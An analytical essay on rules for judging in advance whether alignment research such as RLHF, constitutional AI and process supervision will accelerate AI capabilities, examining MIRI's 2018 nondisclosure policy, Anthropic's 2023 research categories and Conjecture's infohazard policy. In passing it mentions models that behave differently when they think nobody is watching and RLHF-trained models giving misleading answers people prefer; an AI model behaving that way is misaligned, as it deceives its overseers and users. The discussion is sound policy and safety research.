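# Tests for judging in advance whether alignment research will advance AI capabilities

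## What a test made in advance has to decide

Alignment research tries to get AI systems to do what their builders and users want. Some of it also makes those systems better at ordinary tasks, which worries researchers who think faster progress in AI leaves less time to make it safe. Several of these researchers and their organisations have proposed ex ante tests, which are rules for judging alignment research before anyone knows its effects. The longest-running dispute concerns reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a training method that alignment researchers helped to invent, and which was later used in ChatGPT and proved very valuable commercially.

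### Alignment, capabilities and side effects

Christiano (2020), in *Current work in AI alignment*, separates alignment from competence by defining an aligned system as one that tries to do what people want, whether or not it is competent enough to succeed. AI safety is a wider term. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, argue that a project belongs to the field if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harms from AI systems. Both definitions depend on aims, the system's in the first and the researcher's in the second, so neither determines what other effects the work will have.

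*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) distinguishes forward alignment, which seeks safety through training and design, from backward alignment, which limits the harm from imperfectly aligned systems through monitoring, adversarial evaluation and governance controls. Forward methods change the model, so they can directly change what it is able to do, whereas monitoring a finished model mostly can't. The three disputed techniques, RLHF, constitutional AI and process supervision, are all forward methods.

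General capabilities are abilities useful across most tasks. In *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022) list accuracy on typical tasks, reasoning on typical problems and sequential decision-making in typical environments. The word "typical" is needed because, by the no free lunch theorem, no method can do better than the rest across all possible tasks. A capability externality is an increase in general capabilities as a side effect of safety research.

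In anomaly detection, for example, a detector should flag a picture unlike anything in an image classifier's training data instead of letting the classifier guess. Hendrycks and Mazeika show that ordinary classifiers with better accuracy on ImageNet (a standard set of labelled photographs) also tend to be better at anomaly detection. A researcher can therefore raise the detection score just by building a stronger classifier, in which case the gain in accuracy is a capability externality. The researcher can also improve detection while leaving accuracy about the same.

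Commercial value is different from capability, though people often confuse the two. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (March 2023) mentions a recurring debate over whether RLHF "really" was safety research, given that it also generates economic value. A chatbot that stops insulting its users will sell better but may reason no better than before. The extra sales can still speed up the field by paying for larger models, and any estimate of acceleration should include that effect even though capability benchmarks won't measure it.

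### Differential progress and the alignment tax

The case for caring about by-products goes back to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who set out a principle of differential technological development in *Existential Risks* (2002). Bostrom argued that probably nobody can prevent a feasible technology with large commercial potential, because the world has many independent powers and limited surveillance. For a technology such as self-replicating nanobots, a single breach of a ban could be terminal. But people can influence how fast technologies arrive, and perhaps in what order, so Bostrom said they should slow the dangerous ones and hasten the beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the hazards of the others. In biotechnology, that means promoting vaccines, antiviral drugs and sensors while delaying biological weapons. Bostrom counted advances that help attack and defence equally as neutral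 for security, with an exception for countries "we identify as responsible".

The principle leaves open which technologies are dangerous. Bostrom himself included superintelligence among his examples of technologies worth hastening. He argued that people will have to face its dangers eventually and that getting it early would help against other risks. A reader who fully accepted this argument would have little reason to fear capability externalities. The later tests rest on a more pessimistic view of faster AI progress.

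Hendrycks and Mazeika applied the idea to AI research. General progress already improves many safety metrics. For example, pretraining, the initial training of a model on a large general dataset, makes models more accurate and also helps with several robustness and monitoring goals. Safety research should therefore improve safety by more than general progress would have, and that surplus is differential progress. Suppose each extra point of general capability ordinarily adds *b* points on some safety metric. A method that adds *s* points of safety and *c* points of capability makes differential progress when *s* > *b* × *c*. If *b* is one half, a method that adds 4 points of safety and 2 of capability meets this condition, because ordinary progress of 2 points would have added only 1 point of safety. The method still has an externality of 2 points, so it could fail a stricter rule.

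The idea of an alignment tax addresses part of the same question from the developer's side. LessWrong's *Alignment Tax*, an entry on a discussion forum, defines it as what a developer gives up to ensure that a system is aligned, compared with building an unaligned alternative. This may be developer time, computing power or performance. The tax ranges from zero, where nobody has a reason to deploy the unaligned version, to a maximum, where aligning the system destroys all its performance. Wiktionary's *alignment tax* traces the phrase to Christiano's talk, first given in August 2019, in which he credited the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky with the idea.

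Jan Leike, who led alignment work at OpenAI at the time, split the alignment tax into performance, development and time-to-deployment taxes in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* (2022). He measured the performance tax as the extra computing a model needs at run time to match the score it would have had without alignment. A model that must always write two answers and keep the better one to match that score has a performance tax of 100%. The tax is negative when alignment training raises performance, and a single technique can have both positive and negative taxes. Leike roughly guessed that InstructGPT, an RLHF-trained descendant of the language model GPT-3, cost 5–20% of GPT-3's development budget. Most of OpenAI's customers still preferred it to untuned models of similar size.

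Leike wanted the tax to be as low as possible, because competition keeps companies from using techniques that make their products worse. But a negative tax on general performance is also a capability externality. A rule that rejected every technique with a negative tax would reject the ones that companies are most likely to adopt.

### Pursuing, publishing and deploying

When people argue about whether a laboratory "should have done" RLHF, they may be arguing about whether it should have pursued the project, published the results, or deployed them in a product. The answers can differ. For example, Anthropic pursues capabilities research but, by its own account, generally doesn't publish it. It trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022, put safety research ahead of public release, and had begun deploying the model by March 2023, when the gap between Claude and the public state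 of the art had narrowed.

Each decision also reveals different information. The people working on an unpublished project learn from it, while publishing a paper makes the method available to everybody and, unlike starting a project, can't be reversed. Releasing a product can show competitors that a method works even if the method stays secret, which is presumably why Anthropic aims to be careful about demonstrating frontier capabilities even without publication.

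Researchers and laboratories have proposed four main tests, and they don't all govern the same decision.

The default-nondisclosure rule comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the theory of alignment. Under the policy in MIRI's *2018 update our new research directions* (2018), most results stay internal unless someone explicitly decides to release them, usually for a specific safety benefit. The rule doesn't limit what researchers pursue, and MIRI adopted it partly to let them follow ideas without first worrying where they might lead.

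Aim-based classification sorts projects by what they try to achieve. Anthropic's categories are capabilities, alignment capabilities (new training methods that make models more helpful, honest and harmless) and alignment science (finding out whether models really are aligned). Although Anthropic classifies projects, the category again affects publication. Anthropic works in all three categories, and it gave the state of the competition as the deciding factor in when to deploy Claude.

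Hendrycks and Mazeika's measured-differential test compares a method's effect on a safety metric with its effect on general capabilities. They addressed it to researchers, so it applies to choosing what to pursue and what to report in a paper. Nobody can measure a method that doesn't exist yet, so in practice the test applies to the decision whether to continue after the first experiments. The same is true of its strict form, the minimal-externalities rule, which accepts only work with almost no effect on general capabilities.

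The remaining test, net benefit, is whether the work's expected safety gain exceeds the expected harm from the acceleration it causes. This test can apply to all three decisions, but the expected gain and harm change with each one. A technique that barely speeds up the field as an internal experiment may speed it up a great deal as a product.

So two tests can appear to disagree about a technique when they apply to different decisions. MIRI's rule could keep a paper unpublished even if the research behind it passes the net-benefit test.

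### What makes a test usable

A test can use only information that exists when someone applies it. A researcher's aim is available from the start. Benchmark scores are available only after the first experiments, and only for the models that exist then. The long-run effect on the field is not yet known, and MIRI admitted that researchers can seldom foresee where an insight will lead in a decade.

*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) points out that alignment research, unlike mainstream AI research, has to demonstrate what a system cannot be made to do rather than what it can do, and that such claims of absence should have to survive severe attempts to refute them. The claim that a method will not advance capabilities is also a claim of absence, and it covers everything that other people may later build on the method, so a few unchanged benchmark scores are weak evidence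 for it.

A usable test also needs a threshold. The forum post *Dual-useness is a ratio* argues that most practical alignment techniques, including RLHF, both shorten the time to advanced AI and raise the chance of success, and that nobody should reduce this to a yes or no. That seems right as a description, but the final decision is still a yes or no, so someone has to say how much acceleration a given safety gain is worth. They should do so before looking at the case, or they will adjust the threshold to suit a project they favour.

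A test should also lead informed judges to the same verdict. If two of them apply the same rule to the same project and reach opposite verdicts, the results depend more on the judges than on the rule. This can easily happen with honesty research. Anthropic places some of its own on the border between alignment science and alignment capabilities. Hendrycks and Mazeika split truthfulness into accuracy, calibration (stating the right degree of confidence) and honesty, and count accuracy as a general capability. If a project trains a model to make fewer false statements, one judge might call it honesty research, while another notices that the model improved mainly by learning more facts and calls it capabilities research.

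Even a test that meets all these conditions can pass work that later advances capabilities or block work that would not have. A fair assessment has to count both errors, since a test could avoid the first by blocking everything and the second by passing everything. Wrongly passed work leaves papers and products to examine, but wrongly blocked work is harder to count because nobody gets to see what it would have done. Looking back only at famous techniques that did advance capabilities will therefore make strict tests look better than they are. The remedy is to run the same tests on safety work that had little such effect.

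These errors concern only the prediction, not whether the decision was good. Someone using the net-benefit test may predict that a technique will advance capabilities and accept it anyway because the safety gain looks larger. If capabilities then advance about as much as expected, the prediction was correct, even if accepting the technique was a mistake.

### Three techniques and a way of judging them

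In RLHF, people compare pairs of a model's outputs, and a second model learns from the comparisons to predict which outputs people will prefer. Training then rewards the first model for outputs that the second model scores highly. Harding and Kirk-Giannini explain that this is useful for complex language tasks because people can judge an answer more easily than they can write a good one. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published the founding paper in June 2017. OpenAI made InstructGPT the default in its paid service for developers in January 2022 and released ChatGPT that November.

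Constitutional AI replaces much of the human feedback used in training with feedback from a model. The model criticises and revises its own answers using a list of written principles, then compares answers using the same principles to provide the training signal. Anthropic published the method in December 2022 and opened Claude to customers in March 2023.

Process supervision rewards the individual steps of a model's reasoning, while ordinary training rewards only the final answer. DeepMind published an early comparison of the two approaches on school mathematics problems in November 2022, and OpenAI followed with a larger study in May 2023. It is much harder to tell when products began to use process supervision, because OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024 without disclosing in any detail what its training had rewarded.

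To judge these cases fairly, the judge must fix a date for each decision and ignore everything learned afterwards. For the decision to publish RLHF, the date is just before June 2017, when the evidence came from simulated robots and Atari games, so the verdict can't take chatbots into account. For the decision to deploy it, the date is January 2022, when there was much more evidence. The judge then applies each rule exactly as written. Where the wording leaves a gap, such as how specific a "specific anticipated safety upside" must be, the judge has to choose a reading, state it, and check whether another reasonable reading would reverse the verdict. If it would, the test fails the requirement that judges agree.

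Records of what researchers expected at the time would help, but they are scarce. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) recommends that technical alignment papers routinely include a short assessment of whether the technique makes dangerous misuse more likely. Misuse is a separate worry from capability externalities, but a similar paragraph on capabilities in the 2017 papers would have recorded the researchers' forecast. Without one, anyone reconstructing that forecast already knows the outcome.

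Nobody could have applied any of these rules, as written, to the first RLHF paper, because all three were published later. MIRI announced its policy in November 2018, Hendrycks and Mazeika wrote in June 2022, and Anthropic published its categories in March 2023. The last two were partly responses to RLHF. Hendrycks and Mazeika use training language models on user preferences as an example of a safety goal with predictable capability effects, and Anthropic offers its categories partly to explain why RLHF counts as safety research. Because both groups already knew about RLHF, a sensible verdict on it is weak evidence that either rule can predict anything. MIRI's policy is the exception, since it predates the use of RLHF in any commercial language model.

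## Withholding results by default: MIRI's 2018 policy

MIRI announced its policy on Thanksgiving Day 2018, in a post that several staff members wrote and Nate Soares, the executive director, signed. Most of what MIRI's researchers discovered would stay internal unless someone explicitly decided to release it, "based usually on a specific anticipated safety upside". This wording allowed for results outside the default and for releases on other grounds. Soares didn't say who would make the decisions or how. AI researchers usually post their papers online as soon as they finish them, and Axios' *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* called MIRI's move the most extreme reaction yet to worries about publishing dangerous work.

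Because the policy restricted only release, MIRI's researchers could discuss any idea with colleagues, however close it came to AI capabilities. They no longer had to think through the dangers of a worrying idea before mentioning it inside MIRI, and could leave that until someone wanted to share it outside MIRI.

### The reasons for withholding

The argument depends on the kind of research MIRI was doing, which Soares calls deconfusion. He means learning to think about a subject without constantly talking nonsense. For example, the best mathematicians of 1700 were confused about infinity and couldn't have explained what happens when you subtract it from both sides of an equation. Georg Cantor and others later worked out coherent concepts that students now learn.

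In 2017 MIRI began looking for this sort of clarity about optimisation. It wanted new foundations, transparent from the start, as an alternative to gradient descent, the step-by-step adjustment of a network's parameters by which nearly all modern AI systems learn. MIRI wanted these foundations to apply as broadly as gradient descent does, though it wasn't trying to beat existing methods on speed or ease of use. A complete success would have been a new general way of building AI, which helps explain the nervousness about publishing.

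On this view, an insight into alignment may or may not lead to ideas about capabilities years later. Soares illustrates the harmless case with interval arithmetic, a way of tracking rounding errors in computer calculations. An ordinary square-root function takes one number and returns one. The interval version takes a lower and an upper bound and returns bounds on the answer, so an input between 4 and 9 gives an output between 2 and 3. Working this out takes careful thought about errors, but it doesn't make any calculation faster. The only reason to use it is to be sure that the error is no larger than you assumed. If alignment insights are like this, MIRI should spread them as widely as it can, so that capabilities researchers adopt them.

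Probability and statistics, by contrast, were central to how researchers discovered machine learning, and researchers still think about their algorithms in those terms. Probability theory can't classify pictures of cats on its own, though, and a programmer can build a network that does without thinking much about probability. A mathematician working out the odds in games of chance could not have foreseen the theory's role in machine learning. If alignment insights are like probability theory, Soares thinks it is much less clear that publishing them does any good.

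MIRI thought it too hard to sort its results into these two kinds in advance, so it didn't try. The difference between interval arithmetic and probability theory lies in what other people later built on each, and it's very hard to know what will follow five or ten years after an insight. Soares therefore treats many insights near alignment as "potentially capabilities-relevant until proven harmless", and accepts that the wait for proof may be very long.

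His own example arguably weakens his argument. Anyone who understood interval arithmetic when it was new could see that it adds work to every calculation, so people can recognize at least some harmless results as harmless from the start. MIRI could have asked its researchers to identify and publish those results, and withheld only the doubtful ones.

Publication can't be undone, so waiting also preserves options. MIRI could decide later which findings to develop, with differential progress in mind, and whether to share each one with the public, with other closed safety groups, or only with groups that take security seriously.

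The last part of the argument is psychological. Soares reports that MIRI's researchers, himself included, shied away from ideas whose capability implications they hadn't yet worked through. MIRI then tried closed retreats and rooms, where everyone knew that nothing would get out without a tedious process and everyone's support. The researchers reported thinking more freely and brainstorming more widely, though these impressions don't show that they discovered more. Other people recognised the problem. David Manheim, replying on LessWrong to *On MIRI's new research directions* (Bensinger 2018), which linked to the policy, said that biosecurity has the same problem, since talking publicly about how to prevent an attack may give someone the idea. One researcher whom MIRI funded, but whom the policy didn't directly affect, later described publishing nearly everything but not pursuing ideas that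 seemed likely to increase risk, which is the kind of self-restriction MIRI wanted to eliminate.

Some of MIRI's reasons for not publishing had nothing to do with capabilities. It was in a hurry, writing papers takes time, and it thought outsiders would get little from half-finished ideas. Soares compares such ideas to Michael Faraday's notebooks, hundreds of pages on electromagnetism that most physicists could skip once James Clerk Maxwell had reduced them to a few equations. So outsiders can't infer that MIRI considers an unpublished result dangerous, since it may just not have written the result up.

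The worry about capabilities also matters less if advanced AI is close. Soares points out that if deep learning has nearly produced it already, a new theory of optimisation has little time to influence capabilities research, and most of the theory's value comes from what it can do for deep-learning systems directly. MIRI's staff disagreed about timelines in 2018, and he didn't want a policy that was safe only if timelines were short. By autumn 2023, the median forecast among MIRI's researchers was nine years to artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can match people across most kinds of work. By Soares's reasoning, that forecast weakens the case for keeping foundational theory secret. It doesn't weaken the case for withholding a technique that a laboratory could add to its training runs next month, because such a technique can speed up the field even when timelines are short.

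### Costs and an exception

MIRI said it hadn't adopted the policy years earlier because it expected serious drawbacks. It would have more trouble attracting and assessing new researchers, it would get less outside feedback, and donors would have less information to judge its work by. Secrecy also causes social strain and extra administrative work. Researchers elsewhere would lose insights that might have helped them, though this worried Soares less, because he saw little sign that they were getting much from MIRI's work. The longer MIRI withheld a result, the more likely someone else was to spend time rediscovering it.

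Some of the people the policy would disadvantage replied to Bensinger. A student planning a dissertation on AI agents of limited ambition said it would be frustrating to duplicate MIRI's insights, but allowed that the policy might still be worthwhile. Donald Hobson was thinking of people who might join MIRI in five years and were preparing by reading its published work. He suggested that MIRI post rough notes once it understood an area well enough to be confident that it was safe. John Maxwell saw some benefit in separate teams, because they are unlikely to all overlook the same fatal flaw. NASA has three teams write the same software independently for this reason, but it then compares the versions, which secret research programmes can't do.

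MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020) reports that the institute received about $6.4 million that year, including $4.38 million from the foundation Open Philanthropy, and spent slightly more than $7.4 million. MIRI skipped its formal winter fundraiser, partly because support had been so strong. So the nondisclosure policy hadn't driven away its largest donor in the first two years.

People deciding whether to give smaller sums had more trouble. In the discussion under *MIRI's 2025 fundraiser*, one reader asked for a list of outputs, or at least the hours spent on any project too dangerous to describe. Duncan Sabien, a MIRI employee, answered that MIRI published no exhaustive list because it wanted the freedom to try odd things without justifying each one, not because it feared speeding up AI.

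MIRI also exempted one research agenda from this policy. Evan Hubinger joined after an internship at OpenAI, under an agreement with MIRI that his research would stay public by default. He worked on inner alignment, the problem of whether a trained system ends up pursuing the goal that its training rewarded, and thought this work needed collaboration with both safety researchers and the wider machine-learning community. He still planned to review possible harms before publishing, but he would try to publish anything he didn't believe posed a meaningful risk.

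This exception is hard to reconcile with the argument for the rule. Hubinger worked on the kind of machine learning that laboratories were already using, where a useful idea could reach practice quickly. The researchers covered by the default worked on foundations that MIRI itself guessed most outsiders would consider of no practical interest. MIRI may have had good grounds for thinking his agenda safe. But Hubinger publicly gave the value of collaboration as the reason, which doesn't indicate whether the work would advance capabilities, so the case doesn't help anyone else tell a safe agenda from a dangerous one.

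### What became of the withheld research

By December 2020 Soares had concluded that the main programme begun in 2017 had "largely failed". Neither he nor Yudkowsky still had enough hope in it to keep it as their main work. Soares was unsure whether the theory was wrong, the problem too hard or the execution poor. Some staff left, some tried to rescue parts of the programme, and others moved to new projects. MIRI described the programme only in outline and kept most of its other research private by default.

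In 2023 MIRI shifted its priorities from research towards policy and public communication. By then it thought alignment research was very unlikely to succeed in time, and that year the public and policymakers had taken warnings about extinction more seriously than it expected. In the discussion of *MIRI's 2025 fundraiser*, Sabien said a research push in 2020 and 2021 was the right bet at the time but "resulted in (essentially) nothing". That push may have been the last part of the same programme.

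This outcome doesn't settle whether MIRI was right to withhold the work. A theory can fail to make AI easier to align and still contain something useful for capabilities, and only people who have seen the work can say whether this one did. The failure also doesn't show that secrecy did any damage. Outside critics might have found the flaw sooner if MIRI had published, but by one reader's account, few outsiders had checked its work closely even when it published freely, and those who did, such as Christiano, mostly said they didn't see why it would succeed. MIRI had continued its research despite those doubts.

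Release decisions would be better evidence, but there are hardly any. The clearest one came before the policy. MIRI spent almost six months deciding whether to publish logical induction, a method for assigning sensible probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has proved or refuted, and released it in 2016. Two years later, Soares observed that machine-learning researchers weren't using it. The judgement that it was harmless had held up so far, but this was an easy case because the work involved only a moderate amount of mathematics and no practical engineering.

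In the 2018 post Soares also said he had solved the original version of the tiling agents problem, which asks how an agent can trust a successor that reasons as well as it does. He promised a paper "soon. Or, at least, eventually", explaining that he wasn't putting much time into writing papers. The paper hadn't appeared a year later. An outsider might well be wrong to count this as a result that MIRI had judged too risky to publish.

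In 2020 MIRI did publicise two new theories. Cartesian frames describe an agent without assuming a fixed boundary between it and its environment, and infra-Bayesianism deals with reasoning when the truth may not be among the hypotheses the reasoner considers. MIRI explained why it found them interesting, but not what safety benefit it expected from releasing them or what harm it had considered. It also warned that its public work did not represent the rest. Anyone checking the rule would need MIRI's forecasts of benefit and harm, and would have to compare the released results with the withheld ones.

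When the policy was new, Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, told Axios that it was useful if only because it "generates data for the community" about the consequences. Eight years later, the community has very little of that data. *Publication Policies and Model-Sharing Decisions* recommends that laboratories store findings in private, time-stamped repositories, which would have helped. If somebody else later published the same idea, the laboratory could prove when it first had it, and outsiders could at least see how long secrecy had delayed the idea's publication.

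### Later rules of the same kind

The alignment company Conjecture turned the idea into a procedure in its *Internal Infohazard Policy* (2022), which covers information that would bring AGI sooner. Staff may share a secret project only with named individuals, a private project with certain groups, and a public project with anyone. A new project starts as secret if it could "conceivably lead to capabilities progress". Anyone can ask for a project to be secret, and the coordinator, Conjecture's head Connor Leahy, has to justify a refusal.

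Conjecture keeps secrets even from most of its own staff, and justifies this with a calculation. If each of 30 people has a 95% chance of keeping every secret, the chance that all of them do is 0.95^30, or about 21%. Even at 99% each, it is only about 74%. By restricting information this way, Conjecture gives up some of the free discussion among colleagues that MIRI had hoped to gain.

Every member and a strong majority of trusted outsiders must agree before a private project can be made public, but nobody has to name a safety benefit. Conjecture was considering Yudkowsky, Christiano and Hubinger, among others, as the trusted outsiders.

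Conjecture also tells staff to presume that certain things are hazardous, including code, techniques and theories for training networks faster, and the news that Conjecture is interested in a published technique for doing so. This list is more concrete than anything MIRI offered, but it covers only the obvious cases. In other cases, "conceivably" is broad enough to include almost all alignment research. Yet Conjecture also tells employees they can discuss an idea freely if it helps alignment and probably won't boost capabilities. Because these thresholds differ, two careful employees could reach opposite verdicts on the same idea. Conjecture planned to write better guidelines after trying the policy for some months.

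Keivan Navaie, in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (July 2026), reverses the default. Researchers publish their evidence unless a committee approves a restriction, and a four-level "disclosure ladder" sets out what they may hold back:

- **L0:** they publish everything the law allows.
- **L1:** they publish with sensitive prompts, model weights or attack details blacked out.
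- **L2:** they show the sensitive material only to vetted outsiders, such as a team trying to replicate the result.
- **L3:** they announce the restriction and its reasons now, and release the material once the risk has fallen.

The committee must include at least the lead researcher, a safety reviewer with no connection to the study and an outside expert. They must record who could misuse the material and in what way, the likelihood and severity of the harm, what could reduce it, which level applies, and when they will reconsider. Any missing part is reason enough to refuse the restriction. A public log lists the members' names and the type of material they withheld, but not its contents. Anyone who contests the decision gets a second review by a committee with at least half new members.

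A log like this would make MIRI's rule much easier to assess, because outsiders could see how often researchers withheld something and until when. But *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* addresses misuse, where somebody uses the material to do harm. Capability externalities can arise without misuse, as when laboratories adopt a better training method for ordinary commercial reasons, so a committee worried about them would have to replace the question about misuse with one about acceleration. Navaie also asks much less of early conceptual work, which needs only clearly labelled conjectures and notes on uncertainty and conflicts of interest. Most of what MIRI withheld would probably have fallen into this category.

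### Whether a default is a test at all

One could object that MIRI's rule isn't a test, because it withholds all results by default instead of separating research that will advance capabilities from research that won't. That judgement comes only when somebody proposes a release, and the only guidance MIRI gave for making it was a phrase about safety upside.

Soares replies that MIRI's future staff will be better placed to judge, because they'll have seen where an idea led inside MIRI and what the rest of the field has found in the meantime. If another laboratory publishes the same insight, for instance, MIRI has little reason to keep it secret. Postponing a decision makes sense when useful information is coming and waiting does little harm. He admits that waiting does some harm, since others get less time to build on whatever MIRI eventually releases.

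However, waiting provides only some of the information. Probability theory became important to machine learning because many people knew it and tried things with it. If its discoverers had kept it secret, waiting another ten years would have taught them nothing about image classification. Similarly, a small group of alignment theorists who aren't trying to build powerful systems is unlikely to learn how a competitor would use their theorem.

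MIRI's release criterion also has a gap. It mentions only the expected safety benefit, so taken literally, it would allow the release of any result with a clear safety use, including RLHF, however much the result also advanced capabilities. MIRI surely meant its staff to weigh the harm as well, but then the decision to release is just the net-benefit test, with the burden of proof on whoever wants to publish.

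The default matters only when nobody can estimate a result's benefit or harm, in which case the result stays private. That suits an organisation that would rather withhold many good papers than publish one harmful one. Because the default doesn't require a forecast of what a method will do, it can't distinguish a method that will change the whole industry from one that nobody will use.

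## Sorting projects by their aim: Anthropic's 2023 categories

Under its default, MIRI did not have to forecast what a result would lead to. Anthropic's categories don't require a forecast either, because they depend on a project's aim, which researchers usually know at the start.

### The three categories

Anthropic defines capabilities research as work that aims to make AI systems better at any sort of task, such as writing, generating images or playing games. Its examples are making language models more efficient and improving reinforcement learning algorithms, which let a system learn from rewards. Anthropic doesn't publish most of this research, to avoid speeding up capabilities progress. It uses the results to build the models that its alignment researchers study.

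Alignment capabilities research develops new algorithms for training models to be more helpful, honest, harmless, reliable and robust. Examples include RLHF, constitutional AI, debate (models argue opposing sides in front of a judge) and automated red-teaming (one model searches for inputs that make another misbehave). Anthropic says these techniques are often economically valuable but don't have to be, since an algorithm may be too inefficient to use or may become useful only in stronger models.

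Alignment science investigates whether models are really aligned, how well the training techniques work, and how far the results will carry over to more capable models. It includes mechanistic interpretability (reverse-engineering a network into algorithms that people can understand) and using language models to evaluate other language models. Anthropic compares alignment capabilities to a blue team, which builds defences, and alignment science to a red team, which looks for weaknesses in them. Anthropic also endorses process-oriented learning, the idea behind process supervision, without assigning it to a category.

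Anthropic gives no publication rule for the two alignment categories, though it mentions a "steady stream" of safety research that it has already released. In reply to a question, Chris Olah, one of Anthropic's founders, said the company doesn't consider any area of research automatically safe to publish. It weighs the expected safety benefit of each release against the risk of acceleration, and has a formal review for difficult cases. Olah thought it would be irresponsible to discuss in detail what Anthropic regards as safe. So a project's category creates at most a presumption about whether it will be published, and Anthropic decides by a net-benefit test that outsiders can't check.

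Sorting projects by aim also requires deciding which aim counts. Anthropic says it builds frontier models, the most capable of their time, largely for safety, because methods such as debate work only on large models and the most serious problems may appear only in systems close to human level. Harding and Kirk-Giannini also define AI safety by aims, so much of Anthropic's capabilities research might count as AI safety under their definition. The sorting works only if researchers go by a project's immediate aim and ignore the reason for pursuing it. Anthropic evidently does this, though it doesn't say so explicitly.

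### A project that fits two categories

Suppose a team training a chatbot with RLHF finds a new way of updating the model that reaches the same reward model score with half as many sample answers. This is alignment capabilities research, because the team was trying to make a helpful assistant and found a new algorithm for doing so. But the team has also improved a reinforcement learning algorithm, which is one of Anthropic's own examples of capabilities research.

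The overlap is substantive because the update method works with any numerical score for an answer, whatever its source. In RLHF the score comes from a model of human preferences, but it could also come from a program that checks whether code runs or a sum is right. Anyone who reads the paper can use the method to train a model to be better at programming or mathematics, and will save roughly as much computing if the method works as well there.

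A judge who classifies the project by its main purpose will put it under alignment capabilities and may well publish it, while one who counts any general improvement as capabilities work will keep it internal. Both readings are reasonable, so on this project the test fails the requirement that informed judges agree. The researchers will probably favour the first, since people who have finished a paper usually want to publish it.

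The stricter reading has its own difficulty with the word "helpful". A model that follows instructions more accurately or writes better code is more helpful and also better at a wide range of tasks. If every such gain made a project capabilities research, the alignment capabilities category would exclude most RLHF work and contain little except work on honesty and harmlessness.

A laboratory could also publish the preference data and the safety results but hold back the update method. That would stop most of the leak, but other safety researchers couldn't reproduce the training, and reproducing it is much of the point of publishing an alignment technique.

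### Anthropic's case that RLHF was safety research

Anthropic gives three reasons for counting RLHF as safety research.

Anthropic says that its later safety work on constitutional AI, AI-generated evaluations, automated red-teaming and debate would not have been possible without earlier work on RLHF. This is convincing for constitutional AI, which keeps most of the RLHF procedure but changes who compares the responses. It is less convincing for red-teaming, because one model can search for another's failures even if neither was trained with RLHF, though perhaps less well.

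The larger problem is that Anthropic puts three of these four successors in the same category as RLHF. Anyone who doubts that RLHF was safety research, because it helped commercial chatbots, will have the same doubt about constitutional AI. The AI-generated evaluations are a better example, because they belong to alignment science and are mainly used to find out what a model does.

Anthropic also argues that alignment capabilities work lets AI systems help with alignment research, by making them more honest and more corrigible (willing to let people correct them). An assistant that follows instructions well helps alignment researchers, but it also helps capabilities researchers, and there are more of them. The argument shows differential progress only if alignment research gains more from such assistants than the rest of the field does, and Anthropic gives no reason to expect that. By 2026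 the company was treating AI's help with capabilities research as a danger. Its risk report that year had a section on automated research and development, and *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), by the independent evaluator METR, mentions that Anthropic monitors internally for signs of acceleration.

The claim about honesty is also doubtful. RLHF rewards answers that people prefer, and people sometimes prefer a wrong answer that sounds right. Anthropic itself worries in the same document that people may accidentally reward misleading advice.

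Its remaining argument is that if alignment research makes models more valuable to people, other developers have an incentive to invest in it. This is Leike's point about the alignment tax, put in terms of gains instead of losses. The argument has some force, but the incentive covers only the alignment that customers notice. A customer will pay for a chatbot that follows instructions, but is much less likely to pay for a study showing that the chatbot behaves differently when its inputs suggest that nobody is watching. Anthropic hopes the incentive will extend to detecting safety failures, but says only that it "may".

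Investors also learn from the same demonstration that chatbots can make money. RLHF attracted whatever alignment spending it did by making models more valuable, which attracted spending on everything else too. Anyone who counts the alignment spending as a benefit of RLHF must also count the other spending as a drawback.

All three arguments are about what RLHF led to, rather than what its inventors were trying to do. If the aim settled the matter, Anthropic could simply have said that the inventors wanted to make AI safer. When challenged, it argues from consequences, so it has to count the acceleration too. Its arguments may show that RLHF did some good for safety, but they don't include an estimate of how much RLHF sped up the field.

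### The size of the side effect

Projects with the same aim can have very different side effects. Debate and RLHF are both alignment capabilities research, but by March 2023 only RLHF had helped create a large consumer product. Knowing the category would not have been enough to predict which one would. Anthropic accepts that economic value varies within the category, but doesn't sort projects further by that value.

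Anthropic says it must make every effort to avoid safety-motivated research that accelerates the deployment of dangerous technologies. It lists constitutional AI, which reduces the need for human feedback, among the early signs of AI speeding up its own development. It also says that if alignment turns out to be easy, its alignment work will probably bring forward the benefits of advanced AI. That speed-up would be welcome if alignment is easy but harmful if it is hard, and Anthropic says it doesn't know which is true.

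Anthropic comes closest to an answer in the document when it says it also tries to be careful about demonstrating frontier capabilities, even when it publishes nothing. Its example is the delay in releasing the first Claude, a real commercial sacrifice because it gave up a lead over ChatGPT. If Anthropic had launched the model as soon as it was trained, people might have seen a capable chatbot about half a year before ChatGPT, and the investment that followed ChatGPT might also have come sooner.

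Still, limiting demonstrations of a product doesn't prevent the side effect at issue in the objection, because that can spread through published research. In December 2022, while Claude was still closed to customers, Anthropic published constitutional AI, one of the methods it was developing for training such models. Competitors could read about the method and use it without access to Claude.

Anthropic ended the delay because Claude's lead had narrowed. This makes sense for a single company, because releasing a model no better than what people already have shows them little that is new. But it means the least cautious competitor decides how long the delay lasts. OpenAI's launch of ChatGPT removed most of the reason for holding Claude back, and would have done so whether or not anyone had solved the safety problems Anthropic wanted time to study.

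Not publishing capabilities research has a similar limit. MIRI had no products, so its unpublished ideas went unused. Anthropic, however, puts its unpublished improvements into Claude. Competitors don't learn the method, but they see a better model and have to respond to it.

### OpenAI's earlier clause on publishing

OpenAI drew a similar line in its Charter in 2018, the same year as MIRI's policy. It wrote that it was publishing most of its AI research at the time, but expected safety and security concerns to "reduce our traditional publishing in the future" and expected sharing safety, policy and standards research to become more important.

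This is a forecast, and OpenAI didn't say what would count as a safety concern, who would decide, or how much less it would publish. Anthropic's statement about capabilities work describes current practice and gives acceleration as the reason. OpenAI's "safety and security concerns" could include acceleration, but they could equally mean misuse or theft.

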